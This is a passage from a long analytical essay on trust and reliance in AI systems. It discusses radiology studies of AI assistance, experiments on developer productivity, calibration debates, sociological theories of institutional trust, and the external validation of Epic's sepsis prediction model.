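A more serious limitation is that participants in the first two studies read short descriptions of AI systems and said whether they would follow them. In one of these studies, a statistical model that included the trust scores explained more than 70% of the variation in those intentions. But people who have just said they are confident in a system are likely to say they would follow its advice, so this figure is less impressive than it sounds. Behaviour is harder to predict, and in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance explained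 about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the AI.

Questionnaires are also a poor basis for calibration, since a trust rating of 5 out of 7 cannot be compared with an accuracy of 90%. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) tried to put trust and trustworthiness on one scale. Their chatbot prototype estimates the user's trust and the system's trustworthiness as numbers between 0 and 1, subtracts one from the other, and issues a warning if the gap is too large. About 85% of the weight in the trust estimate comes from whether the user accepted the chatbot's outputs, so it mostly measures reliance. The trustworthiness estimate starts from a general benchmark and changes when an observer enters a judgement. After 15 sessions, Ding and colleagues concluded that such a system should compare the underlying evidence rather than two scores derived from it.

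A survey can still be useful for measuring how much people trust a system. If the department's doctors rate the classifier much lower after a software update, the manager has a reason to find out why. She should not set a higher score as a target, because the right level of trust depends on how good the classifier is.

### Decisions without a known right answer

Some researchers doubt that calibration should be the goal. The subtitle of Chiou and Lee (2023), *Trusting Automation*, refers to designing for "responsivity and resilience", where the 2004 article Lee co-wrote had "appropriate reliance". Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, go further and argue that the focus on trust hinders bidirectional alignment, in which people and AI tools work out together what a decision is about and what is uncertain in it.

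In one example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures his head. His trust in the tool was well calibrated, since the tool was right about the distance. But he might have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone with more experience, and the tool never offered those options.

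Benk and Sokol borrow decision theory's distinction between small-world and large-world problems. In a small world, the options and possible outcomes are known, and more information can in principle supply any missing probabilities. In a large world, people do not know all the outcomes and may not be sure of their goals. Benk and Sokol argue that calibration suits only small worlds, because it requires a right answer to judge the AI against, and many decisions have none. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) similarly notes that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer. Calibration also needs a fixed standard, but a conversation with an AI may change what the user wants. And it assumes the options are already known, although identifying them is often the hardest part.

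By this distinction, marking chest X-rays is close to a small-world problem, because a biopsy can eventually show whether a suspicious spot was a tumour. Deciding whether to give up second readings is a large-world problem, because the manager cannot foresee how the doctors' skills will change and has to choose how to weigh quicker results against missed tumours. A chatbot that helps her decide therefore has no error rate for that question.

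The usual answer to such criticism is to define calibration more rigorously, as *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* does. Benk and Sokol reply that such methods assume somebody has already decided what the options and outcomes are worth. They are right, and the same applies to the rule for checking, because nobody can use it until somebody has quantified the loss.

The paper's title claims more than its argument supports. Benk and Sokol say that they do not consider trust irrelevant and that they object to calibration as a general-purpose method. The 1995 model defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, which does not require a known right answer and which people need most when the outcome is uncertain. Benk and Sokol also do not test their alternative, which is to judge a decision by how well its structure reflects the person's goals and whether the strategy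 was suitable. They admit that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success. In practice, a supplier could also defend almost any failure by pointing to a sound process.

Large decisions often contain smaller questions that can be answered. Before ending second readings, the manager can have the department continue them for a few months and count the tumours that only the second reader found.

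## Whether people's reliance follows reliability in practice

The manager could learn who had been right by counting the tumours that only the second reader found. She could learn less from the hospital's routine records, which contain the AI's result and the doctor's diagnosis but often no proof that either was correct.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) uses records of 117,063 chest scans that 389 radiologists signed at eight sites of one American health system between 2012 and 2024. Doctors had ordered the scans because they suspected a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. More than 30% of patients with such a clot die if untreated.

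The sites introduced an AI tool on different dates between August 2019 and July 2022. The tool gave a yes-or-no answer. If it detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and showed an orange alert, with a heat map over the most suspicious image. But the typical radiologist had nearly always opened the scan before the alert arrived, so the tool mostly served as a second opinion.

### How often radiologists agreed with the AI

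AI results were available for 53,880 of the scans. Radiologists agreed with the AI 84% of the time on average when it flagged a clot, and 97% of the time when it found none. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues infer that radiologists accept the AI's result more readily when it finds no clot than when it flags one, but the counts suggest a different interpretation.

| For every 1,000 scans | Radiologist diagnosed a clot | Radiologist found no clot |
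|---|---|---|
| AI flagged a clot | 89 | 17 |
| AI found no clot | 16 | 878 |

Radiologists overruled the AI 17 times in one direction and 16 times in the other. They agreed with a larger share of its all-clears than of its flags mainly because about nine scans in ten showed no clot. A radiologist whose diagnoses were unrelated to the AI's would still agree with about 90% of its all-clears but only about 10% of its flags.

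Agreement does not show reliance either, because the researchers had no record of what a radiologist thought before the alert came.

Radiologists rejected 30% of the flags in the first year and about 12% by the second, and the rate then roughly levelled off. Their disagreement with all-clears stayed at 2% to 3% throughout. Individual radiologists differed widely. The median radiologist went from rejecting around 20% of flags to none, while the most sceptical went from about 65% to 30% and back up to about 50% by the fifth year.

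Some of this spread is probably noise. The median radiologist read about five of these scans a month, so she would see roughly seven flags in a full year. If she rejected half of them, she may have had only three or four doubtful cases. Women rejected 12% of flags and men 18%. Experience, workload and time of day made no clear difference. With so many characteristics tested, the modest gap between women and men could be due to chance.

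The tool also logged how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the flagged image. Those who did this least, for 8% of flags, agreed with 81% of all the flags they received. Agreement was 91% among radiologists who did it for about 26% of flags, and 81% among those who did it for about 45%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues call the middle group's behaviour a possible "sweet spot". They suggest that the least engaged radiologists skipped the flags and used their own judgement, while the most engaged looked closely and found reasons to reject some.

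That label assumes that more agreement is better. If 15% of the flags were false, a radiologist who accepted 91% of them would have accepted some false ones. Cursor movements are also a rough measure of attention, because she could study the scan and ignore the preview.

### Learning or automation bias

Radiologists may have rejected fewer flags over time because they learned from later cases that the flags were usually right, or because they developed automation bias and stopped examining the flags critically. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues note that hospitals or fear of liability may also have encouraged radiologists to side with the AI. The supplier improved the tool's interface over the years. New sites also joined, so the average did not always cover the same group.

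Two radiologists can reject the same share of an AI system's flags but differ in how well they tell correct flags from false ones. Suppose that 88 of every 100 flags are correct. One radiologist accepts exactly those 88. Another accepts 76 of the correct flags and all 12 of the false ones. Both reject 12% of flags, but the first makes no mistakes and the second makes 24.

Follow-up scans might show whether the radiologist or the AI was right when they disagreed. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. When the radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, both found no clot on the second scan in 54% of cases. When the radiologist had rejected an AI flag, both found no clot on the second scan in 65% of cases and both found one in 31%.

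These percentages correspond to only 48 patients in the first group and 26 in the second. More importantly, a clear second scan does not prove that the first diagnosis was wrong, because treatment may have cleared the clot. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both found a clot on the first scan, both found one again in only 36% of follow-up scans. The patients who had a follow-up scan were also unusual, since 96% of patients did not have one.

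Death rates are also weak evidence. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe them as roughly unchanged after the AI was introduced, although in their data deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1% of patients. The share of scans from emergency departments also rose, from 56% to 75%, so the later patients may have been sicker. So far the study only compares the two periods, and the researchers plan to estimate the AI's own effect next.

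Telling learning from automation bias requires knowing which flags were correct, including the ones radiologists accepted. Specialists could reread a random sample from each year without seeing the AI's result or the original report. If radiologists had learned, they would accept more of the correct flags in the second year but no more of the false ones. If they accepted more of both, they would only have become more compliant. Later medical records cannot replace this rereading, because a patient whose flag the radiologist rejected may never have another test, so a missed clot may go unrecorded.

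### Accurate advice that brought no gain

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients. The researchers varied whether a radiologist saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI gave a probability for each condition but no reasons. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

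The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists when measured against the specialists' verdict, so most of them would have done better by copying it. Yet seeing its predictions did not improve their assessments on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history reduced their distance from the specialists' verdict by 4%.

The radiologists' estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's predictions. This shift helped when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent and hurt when its prediction was uncertain. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

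Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two errors. One is that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. In the researchers' model, a person who combines the evidence correctly gives a weight of 1 both to her own view and to what the AI adds to it. The radiologists gave about 0.88 to their own view and 0.26 to the AI.

The radiologists also treated the AI's opinion as separate evidence, although both opinions came largely from the same X-ray. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, and a radiologist who has seen a worrying shadow puts the chance at 40%. The AI has analysed the same shadow, and its estimate is 30%. This should probably reassure her slightly. But if she treats the 30% as separate evidence, she compares it with the usual 10% and takes it as a further sign of disease. With the weights the researchers estimated, she would raise her own figure from 40% to about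 50%.

Double counting information that a person and the AI share can make the person's decision worse than it would have been without the AI, whereas giving the AI too little weight only wastes some of its value. An accurate but unsure prediction did harm through this double counting. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches the same conclusion mathematically for people who treat overlapping information as independent.

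The radiologists' stated opinions of the AI would not have revealed any of this. They had seen its performance figures and fifty example cases before they started. Only 16% considered it inaccurate in a survey at the end, and most of those who commented called it helpful.

The experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that people underweight AI recommendations, even though the AI was often more accurate than they were. Its estimates suggest that people give the AI more weight when they believe it is more accurate, as calibration requires, but still too little.

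These experiments do not conflict with the falling rejection rate for blood clots. Participants in an experiment use an unfamiliar tool briefly, whereas the hospital radiologists had years to get used to theirs. The 30% rejection rate in the first year may have been under-reliance. But the same person can under-rely on the AI and double count during the same morning, so telling them to trust it more, or less, would correct only one of these errors.

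### People, AI, or both

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Compared with the better of the two, the combination tended to do worse in tasks that involved a decision and better in tasks that involved creating something, such as text. It also tended to do better where the people alone had outperformed the AI.

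The systems in those experiments are now old, and the better of the two is a demanding benchmark. A department that must have a doctor sign every report may care more about whether the tool improves on the doctor alone, and some evidence from medicine suggests that it can. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance cut reading time by 27% and raised sensitivity, the share of real disease that readers found, by a relative 12%.

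Researchers have since asked which cases should go to a person, which to the AI and which to both. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best division for their X-rays, taking into account the cost of radiologists' time. Under that division, most cases went either to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI alone, and few went to a radiologist who could see the AI's predictions. Many more would have gone to a radiologist with the AI if radiologists had correctly combined its predictions with their own judgement.

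Regulators and suppliers usually present pairing a doctor with an AI assistant as the cautious choice, but by this calculation it was rarely the most accurate option for the money. However, the calculation assumes that the specialists' opinion is right and that the AI stays as accurate on new patients as it was on these. It also leaves out who would be responsible for a case that no doctor had seen.

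### When the advice is wrong

The AI in the X-ray experiment made its own mistakes, but other researchers plant mistakes to see whether people notice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), an audit of AI agents that read medical images, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. The radiologists read 40 mammograms with an AI's suggested rating on the standard scale of suspicion for breast images. The researchers had made the suggestion wrong for 12 of them.

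Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating in 80% of cases when the AI's suggestion was right, but in only 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%, so experience helped, but even they were wrong in more than half of the cases where the AI was wrong.

This looks like the opposite of the underweighting that Agarwal and colleagues found. The form of the advice may explain part of the difference, because a tired reader can simply adopt a suggested rating but still has to make a decision when given a probability of 30%. The two experiments also measured different things. A radiologist may give the AI too little weight on average and still follow it in cases where she has no firm view. The tool that suggested ratings was also wrong in 12 of 40 cases, much more often than its users had reason to expect, so that experiment shows how people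 respond to errors but not how often errors would mislead them at work.

Labelling advice as coming from an AI may have little effect on whether people rely on it. In a study by Gaube and colleagues, humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made diagnoses significantly worse under either label. Other studies disagree about the effect of the source. Madhavan and Wiegmann, for example, reported that people lose more trust in a machine expert than in a human one when both make errors at the same rate.

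Language models add persuasive wording, which a rating or a circle on a scan lacks. In experiments published in 2025, Steyvers and colleagues showed people a language model's answers to multiple-choice questions, along with the model's explanations, and asked them to estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. The participants generally overestimated how reliable the answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident, although the added length did not make the answers more accurate.

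The researchers also changed the explanations to express more or less doubt, depending on the confidence they measured inside the model. People's estimates then came closer to the model's real accuracy. A supplier can therefore improve or worsen users' calibration by changing only the wording. If the reporting agent writes "no change since the previous scan" in the same confident tone whether or not it found the right scan, the doctor misses the warning that a colleague's hesitation would have given her.

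These participants estimated how accurate the answers were but did not act on them, and nothing depended on whether their estimates were right. A doctor who finds a draft convincing may still open the scan. But if she uses her confidence in the draft to decide whether to open the scan, fluent wording will affect which errors she catches.

### Believed speed and measured speed

People can also misjudge whether an AI tool helps them at all. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested this with 16 software developers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers had contributed to large public software projects for an average of five years and supplied 246 real tasks from those projects. For each task, the researchers chose at random, with equal odds, whether the developer could use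 AI.

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took them 19% longer when they could use AI. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

The developers themselves reported the task times that showed the slowdown, yet still believed afterwards that the tool had sped them up. Someone who knows how long a task took with the tool still has to guess how long it would have taken without it. A doctor who says the reporting agent saves her ten minutes a scan is making the same kind of guess.

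The result is weak evidence about today's tools. The developers mostly used models from early 2025, and Becker and colleagues warned against applying the slowdown to other settings or later models. METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect.

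METR considers even these figures unreliable and thinks the true gain is probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably kept others away. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

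The second experiment does not establish how much the tools helped, but the developers' refusal to work without AI is good evidence that they had come to rely on it heavily. The refusal does little to show that this reliance is justified, because developers in early 2025 had been confident about tools that slowed them down.

### What people report about themselves

Surveys are the quickest way to ask about AI at work, but people's answers may not match their measured performance. METR (2026) published a survey in May in which the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the change in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. METR suspects that they remembered its earlier findings of a gap between what developers believed and what was measured, which is one of its reasons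 for doubting the size of everyone else's estimates.

Answers about trust and checking are somewhat safer, because people know roughly whether they checked something. For a 2025 study, Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. KPMG, a consultancy that sells advice on AI, helped pay for it. Fewer than half of respondents said they were willing to trust AI. But about two-thirds of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy, and more than half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI.

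The first figure covers the general public and the others cover employees who use AI, so they do not prove that the same people distrust AI and rely on it anyway. An employee may have skipped a check because the text was unimportant. People may also understate a habit that could embarrass them. To learn how often staff check drafts, an employer could compare what staff say with the system's log of who opened the original documents.

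### Explanations, confidence scores and first answers

Designers have tried many ways of bringing reliance closer to reliability, most often by adding explanations. In a review of earlier research, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), report that explanations can make people feel that a system is transparent and trust it more without reliably improving their decisions. An explanation helps if it shows users something they can check, such as the spot on a scan that led to a flag, but otherwise it may only make a wrong answer more persuasive.

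Confidence scores seem more promising because they could show people which cases to examine, but radiologists handled uncertain scores badly in the X-ray experiment, which was in effect a test of such scores. Earlier research that Ventura and colleagues cite suggests that the accuracy people observe often influences them more than a stated accuracy or a confidence score. Users also have to compare a score with their own chance of being right, so a score of 70% should carry more weight with a student than with a specialist who is nearly certain.

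Another method is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Psychologists call this kind of method a cognitive forcing function. According to Ventura and colleagues, these methods reduce over-reliance and can improve joint performance, even when the system also gives explanations. The radiologists at Urbanside followed such a rule.

Having people give their own answer before they see the AI's prevents simple copying, but it does not teach them to combine two opinions. In one part of the X-ray experiment, 35 radiologists always assessed a patient without the AI before they assessed the same patient with it. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that the order affected the quality of diagnosis. Paying some participants extra for accuracy also made no significant difference, so the radiologists' errors do not look like laziness, which a bonus might have corrected.

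### Telling users about a system's limits

A supplier could also tell users where its system fails. Ventura and colleagues tested this with 418 members of the British public, in a study they presented as an example of how patients might use AI themselves. Each participant saw 15 pictures of skin lesions, each with an AI's melanoma score, a score for how familiar the picture was to the model, and a heat map. They rated how much they trusted each prediction and how accurate they thought it was, and the best estimators earned a small bonus.

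Before rating the system, some participants saw no examples, others saw examples of confident or unsure predictions, and one group also learned that slightly rotating or blurring a picture could drastically change the result. Only this last group's ratings differed with any consistency from those of people who saw no examples, and even then the gap between trust and actual performance differed significantly in only three of six comparisons. The type of introduction explained about 3% of the variation in how well people's ratings matched the system's performance.

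The particular set of 15 cases explained about ten times as much. Ventura and colleagues conclude that participants noticed how good the predictions in their set were, and that experience matters more than information. This does not quite follow, because the AI's performance varied from set to set, so the gap between rating and performance would have varied too, even if every participant had given every prediction a trust rating of 70 out of 100. The sets explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

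Calibration also did not improve over the 15 cases. Participants' ratings of their trust in a prediction and of its likely accuracy rose and fell almost together. They never had to make a decision, such as whether to see a doctor. The study therefore supports only the conclusion that a warning at the start has a small effect on how lay people rate an AI, and does not show how a warning would affect a radiologist's decisions.

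Hospitals should still insist on knowing a system's limits. A manager can use a list of known weaknesses to change the routine, for instance by requiring a second reading of every bedside scan, which protects patients even if no doctor remembers the list.

### Feedback, in both directions

Many systems let users correct mistakes, partly to improve the model and partly because people like to have some control. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, studied how giving such feedback affects users. In all three of their experiments, the system's accuracy stayed at 80% whatever users did, so any change in how accurate it seemed to them was a mistake on their part.

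In the first experiment, 107 people checked whether software had found the human faces in 90 photographs. Some only marked each result as right or wrong, and others also redrew the boxes around the faces. Over three rounds, participants came to think the system was less accurate. Those who redrew boxes were more inclined to say it had got worse. According to the paper's summary, such feedback lowered trust, but in this experiment neither trust nor estimated accuracy differed significantly between the groups. Believing that the system was learning from them also made no difference.

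The next two experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 students, used software that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. The software listed the five words that most influenced it, and some participants could change the list. In these experiments, people thought the system became more accurate over the rounds. The round explained about 17% of the variation in estimated accuracy among the online workers and 5% among the students, compared with 2% in the experiment with faces.

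Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast to subjectivity. A missed face is plainly a mistake, whereas people can reasonably disagree about which words matter most and may gradually accept the system's choices. This is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways, such as the effort of reading and how obvious the errors were. Participants who gave no feedback also perceived an improvement that had not happened, so feedback cannot have caused that perception.

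This drift is a warning for any organisation that relies on its staff's impressions of a system. The system was steady, and the participants had just judged every case and could see which answers were right, yet their impressions of it fell in one task and rose in the other. A radiologist usually has less information, because she may never learn whether a patient had the disease.

An employer can supply that missing information, but it would have to do so for months before anyone could judge the effect. The experiments with X-rays, skin lesions, faces and textbooks were not designed to tell professionals over a long period how their own cases had turned out. The radiology department could try this by adding to the doctors' ordinary work old scans whose diagnoses are confirmed, including some that the classifier had marked wrongly. It could then show each doctor which wrong marks she had followed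 and which correct ones she had rejected.

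## Trust in the suppliers, auditors and regulators behind a model

The department can run that exercise only after it has bought the classifier. When the manager signed the contract, she had the supplier's accuracy figures and perhaps a certificate from a testing firm, and she knew neither company. Sociologists have long studied how people in this position come to trust others, mostly in banking, insurance and the professions.

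### Trust between strangers

Zucker (1985), in *Production of Trust*, distinguished three sources of trust in the American economy between 1840 and 1920. Process-based trust comes from past dealings. Characteristic-based trust comes from what two parties share, such as family or ethnic background. Institution-based trust depends on formal arrangements, such as professional licences, which work even between people with no common history or background. Mass migration, long-distance trade and the rapid turnover of firms weakened process-based trust, and businesses turned increasingly to institution-based trust.

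The manager has no past dealings with the supplier. Its sales representative may be a former radiologist, which makes conversation easier but gives her little information about the model. Any trust she places in the supplier must therefore rest on institutions.

Bachmann and Inkpen (2007), in *Trust and Institutions*, separate trust based on an institution from trust in the institution. In the first case, a manager trusts the supplier because she knows that the law penalises false claims about a product. She is still trusting the supplier, and the law gives her a reason to. They add that the law supports trust best when it stays in the background. A customer who opens negotiations by threatening to sue damages the relationship, and one who has to sue may never work with the supplier again. Bachmann and Inkpen expect institutions to matter most early in a relationship, when people need to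 establish trust quickly, and when the transaction is unusual. A hospital's first purchase of a diagnostic model fits this description well.

System trust is trust in an arrangement. Luhmann (1979), in *Trust and Power*, contrasted it with personal trust, which comes from familiarity and repeated contact. A patient who swallows an approved medicine without knowing who made it has system trust. Luhmann also thought that only people whose main occupation is checking whether such trust is justified can do so, and that everyone else has to rely on them.

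A supplier may also behave well because it wants to keep a customer. Schilke, Reimann and Cook, in *Trust in Social Relations*, describe a line of research in which people judge a trustee by past dealings, by how much it stands to gain from future ones, and by its reputation among others. On this account, trust should be lower when the relationship will soon end or when the trustee would gain more by cheating now than by continuing it. A hospital therefore has some leverage over a small company that needs its first customers, but much less over the company that runs its patient records, which knows that changing the system is expensive.

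### The guardians of trust

*The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*, an article by the sociologist Susan Shapiro (1987), is the fullest account of trust in unknown organisations. It examines situations in which people hand money, information or authority to strangers whose work they can neither specify nor inspect. Shapiro called trust in these situations impersonal and treated it as a matter of degree.

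People can protect themselves in several ways, and Shapiro explained why each has limits. They can refuse to depend on others, but then they lose the benefits of specialisation. They can spread the risk, for instance by insuring it, but this brings in more strangers. They can deal only with people they know, but knowing a friendly banker is not the same as knowing the huge corporation the banker represents. They can also write a contract, but this works poorly if the customer lacks the expertise to define good work or can't observe whether the other side did it. A hospital that writes "95% accuracy" into a contract also has to specify which patients the figure applies to, who judges the results, and who counts them.

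Other organisations therefore check on trustees on behalf of customers. Shapiro called these organisations, which include licensing boards, auditors, inspectors, rating firms and insurers, guardians of trust, and used the term for the rules they apply as well. The rules require trustees to put the customer's interests before their own, to disclose fully and honestly, and to be competent. They mostly concern procedure, because outsiders can more easily check whether somebody followed the steps than whether the result was good. But a surgeon can follow every required step and still perform an operation that the patient did not need.

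Guardians such as auditors and regulators are strangers with expertise and discretion that their clients lack. They can lie, take bribes, overlook faults or promise more protection than they can give. Shapiro described swindlers who set up a sham insurance company with a reassuring name and used it to "insure" investments in their own worthless firm. The apparent protection persuaded cautious investors to hand over their money. Other swindlers sought inspections, hoping that an incompetent inspector would pass them and so help them sell. Further guardians then emerge to watch the first ones, and they need watching too. Shapiro's answer to the question of who guards the guardians was that trust does.

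She also saw a drawback to guardianship, even when it is honest. Rotating staff, separating duties and limiting discretion make abuse harder, but they also remove some of the experience and flexibility that people were paying for. A hospital that required fresh approval for every change a supplier made would be safe from careless updates, but it would also wait longer for known faults to be corrected.

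Shapiro admitted that she had generalised broadly, with little regard for the evidence. Her article explains how guardians can fail but does not measure how often they do, and she asked why people so rarely take the many opportunities for abuse. Lie-Panis (2026), in *Julie Lie-Panis on Guarding the Guardians*, suggests reputation as an answer, because the community that an institution polices also judges the institution. This is plausible for a village that can see whether its warden does his job, but less plausible for an auditor whose report is confidential, or for a model whose mistakes come to light years later, if at all.

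### Does trust move to the machine?

Lumineau, Schilke and Wang (2023) argue in *Organizational Trust in the Age of the Fourth Industrial Revolution* that digital technology is changing organisational trust in three ways. Its form becomes more impersonal, as trust in a technological system replaces trust between the parties. Its production depends more on characteristics and institutions. People also still have to trust somebody, but the targets of that trust are now the third parties in charge of the technology and the data.

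*Redefining Trust in the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, a summary of the essay for the Mexican business school EGADE, gives two examples. Some banks approve loans entirely digitally, so applicants no longer have to wonder what a loan officer thinks of them. On a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain, people can accept an entry without trusting whoever made it. But there are still people who designed each system, supply its data and can see what customers entered.

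The first claim is persuasive for a blockchain, whose rules a competent programmer can read, but weaker for a learned model. Nobody can read a rule in the classifier that would justify confidence in it, so the manager's confidence depends on its record and on whoever compiled that record. Her trust in the model is therefore largely trust in the supplier's account of it. If she learns that the supplier left difficult scans out of its tests, she has reason to trust the model less, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

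The second claim mixes Zucker's characteristic-based trust with statistical prediction. That kind of trust arises when people recognise that they have something in common. In EGADE's examples, an insurer sorts applicants by background information and a shopping site judges reviewers by their category. The insurer is making a statistical prediction about a group and need not have anything in common with the applicant. An applicant whom the software misclassifies has no shared background to appeal to.

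The third claim is the strongest, though less new than the title suggests. Shapiro had already described long chains of strangers who process other people's money and information, and Zucker had traced such arrangements to the nineteenth century. Digital technology mainly changes who the strangers are and adds more of them. The reporting agent's supplier may have built it around a language model from another company, which trained that model on text from millions of writers. The hospital has a contract only with the supplier.

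The essay reports no measurements of its own, so it cannot show how far trust has moved from AI systems to the institutions around them. *A Review of Trust in Artificial Intelligence* gives some indirect support by citing a national survey. In that survey, the strongest predictor of people's trust in AI was their belief that regulation and governance were adequate, as one would expect if they judge AI by those institutions. But both answers came from the same questionnaire, and generally trusting people may think well of both regulators and AI.

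Staff rely on the machine, but any trust they have goes mostly to organisations, which can make promises and answer for breaking them. According to EGADE's summary, responsibility becomes more diffuse when a digital system fails. A hospital that believes it trusted "the technology" will find it harder to say who let it down.

### Different parties, different losses

Trust means accepting vulnerability, so what counts as a good reason to trust depends on what a person could lose. *A Review of Trust in Artificial Intelligence* covered 102 articles and sorted the dangers they discuss by who faces them: domain experts such as doctors, the end users a decision affects, or society. It also sorted them by five features of AI that make trust difficult: opacity, doubtful accuracy, automation, human-like design and mass data collection.

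A wrong mark exposes the doctor to legal claims and damage to her reputation, and the patient to a missed tumour or worse treatment than other patients get. The danger for society is that a model that works badly for one group of people will do so in every hospital that uses it. With automation, the doctor may lose skill or even her job, and the patient may lose contact with a person who knows her circumstances.

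A safeguard can make one group less vulnerable and another more so. Privacy law gives patients more control over their records, but it also exposes professionals to large fines if they mishandle data. An audit that satisfies the regulator may not help a doctor who mainly worries about being blamed for following the model's mark or for ignoring it.

The scheme omits the manager who buys the system, although she depends on the supplier more directly than anyone else in the hospital. It also omits the supplier, which can lose its reputation if a hospital uses the system carelessly. These omissions partly reflect the research under review. Of the 58 empirical papers, 47 were experiments, which usually put people in the position of a single user. The review recommends studying several groups involved with one system over a long period, which would also show whether their interests conflict.

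### Trust in the employer

Employees seldom choose the models they work with, so they also have to judge whoever chose them. According to *Smart Technology in the Workplace* (Zheng, Schafheitle and van der Werff, 2023), employees judge both their employer's intentions and its abilities. Staff who think well of the employer's character are likely to see a new tool as help, while others may see it as a way to cut jobs. Praising the tool's accuracy does little to reassure the second group, because they doubt the employer's intentions.

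The hospital's classifier could also record how fast each doctor reads and how often she overrules it. A doctor who trusts her employer may see this log as a way to find faults, but one who doesn't may expect the figures to be used in her next appraisal and may start agreeing with the classifier to be safe. In the data, her agreement would look like trust in the classifier, although it came from distrust of her employer.

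Zheng and colleagues recommend anonymising employee data, involving employees in introducing the technology, keeping working life recognisably normal, and providing what they call structural assurance. These are safeguards that give the managers themselves more to lose from misconduct, such as membership of a profession with an enforceable code of ethics. In the hospital, a written rule that nobody may use the log in appraisals would be more convincing than a speech, provided that staff could complain to someone other than the manager.

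The chapter also proposes that managers approve and announce automated decisions, and stresses that employees should perceive technology as a support for human decisions. This proposal deserves more caution, because a manager's approval is a safeguard only if she examines each decision. If she signs whatever the system produces, she has become one of Shapiro's unreliable guardians, and employees who trust the decision because of her signature are mistaken. The chapter's argument is theoretical, and it calls for research into whether the measures work.

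### A sepsis alarm and its published accuracy

Hundreds of US hospitals used a model that warned of sepsis, supplied by Epic, an American company that sells electronic patient record software. The model was proprietary, and hospitals depended mainly on what Epic told them about its accuracy.

Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on their own hospital's patients and published the results in 2021, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They used a common measure of accuracy, the area under the curve, which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's documents reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83, but the model scored 0.63 in Michigan.

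Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the 38,455 hospital stays. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%, although it would have raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. Epic objected that the researchers had not allowed for the adjustments a hospital should make before using the model. That may be true, but customers reading the advertised figure need to know that they must adjust the model before it works.

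In 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before use. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection, so a model that uses the order can appear to predict something the doctor already suspected. In a later Michigan study, Kamran and colleagues (2024) found that the earlier model's accuracy fell close to chance when they counted only predictions made before doctors ordered a blood culture, a test for infection.

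This doesn't prove that Epic was dishonest, since a company can report a correct result for the hospitals it tested and be wrong about the next one. In the terms of the 1995 model, the episode bears first on Epic's ability, and on its integrity only if the company knew that the figures would not carry over. But it took a customer to find the discrepancy, and that customer was unusual in having its own statisticians, access to patients' outcomes and the freedom to publish. A small hospital with the same software would have had to wait for someone else to check the figures.

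### Who decided what the right answer was

Even when a hospital tests a model on its own patients, it has to compare the model's output with answers treated as correct, which developers call "ground truth" or reference labels. The label for a scan may come from a biopsy, or it may only record what one or more doctors thought they saw.

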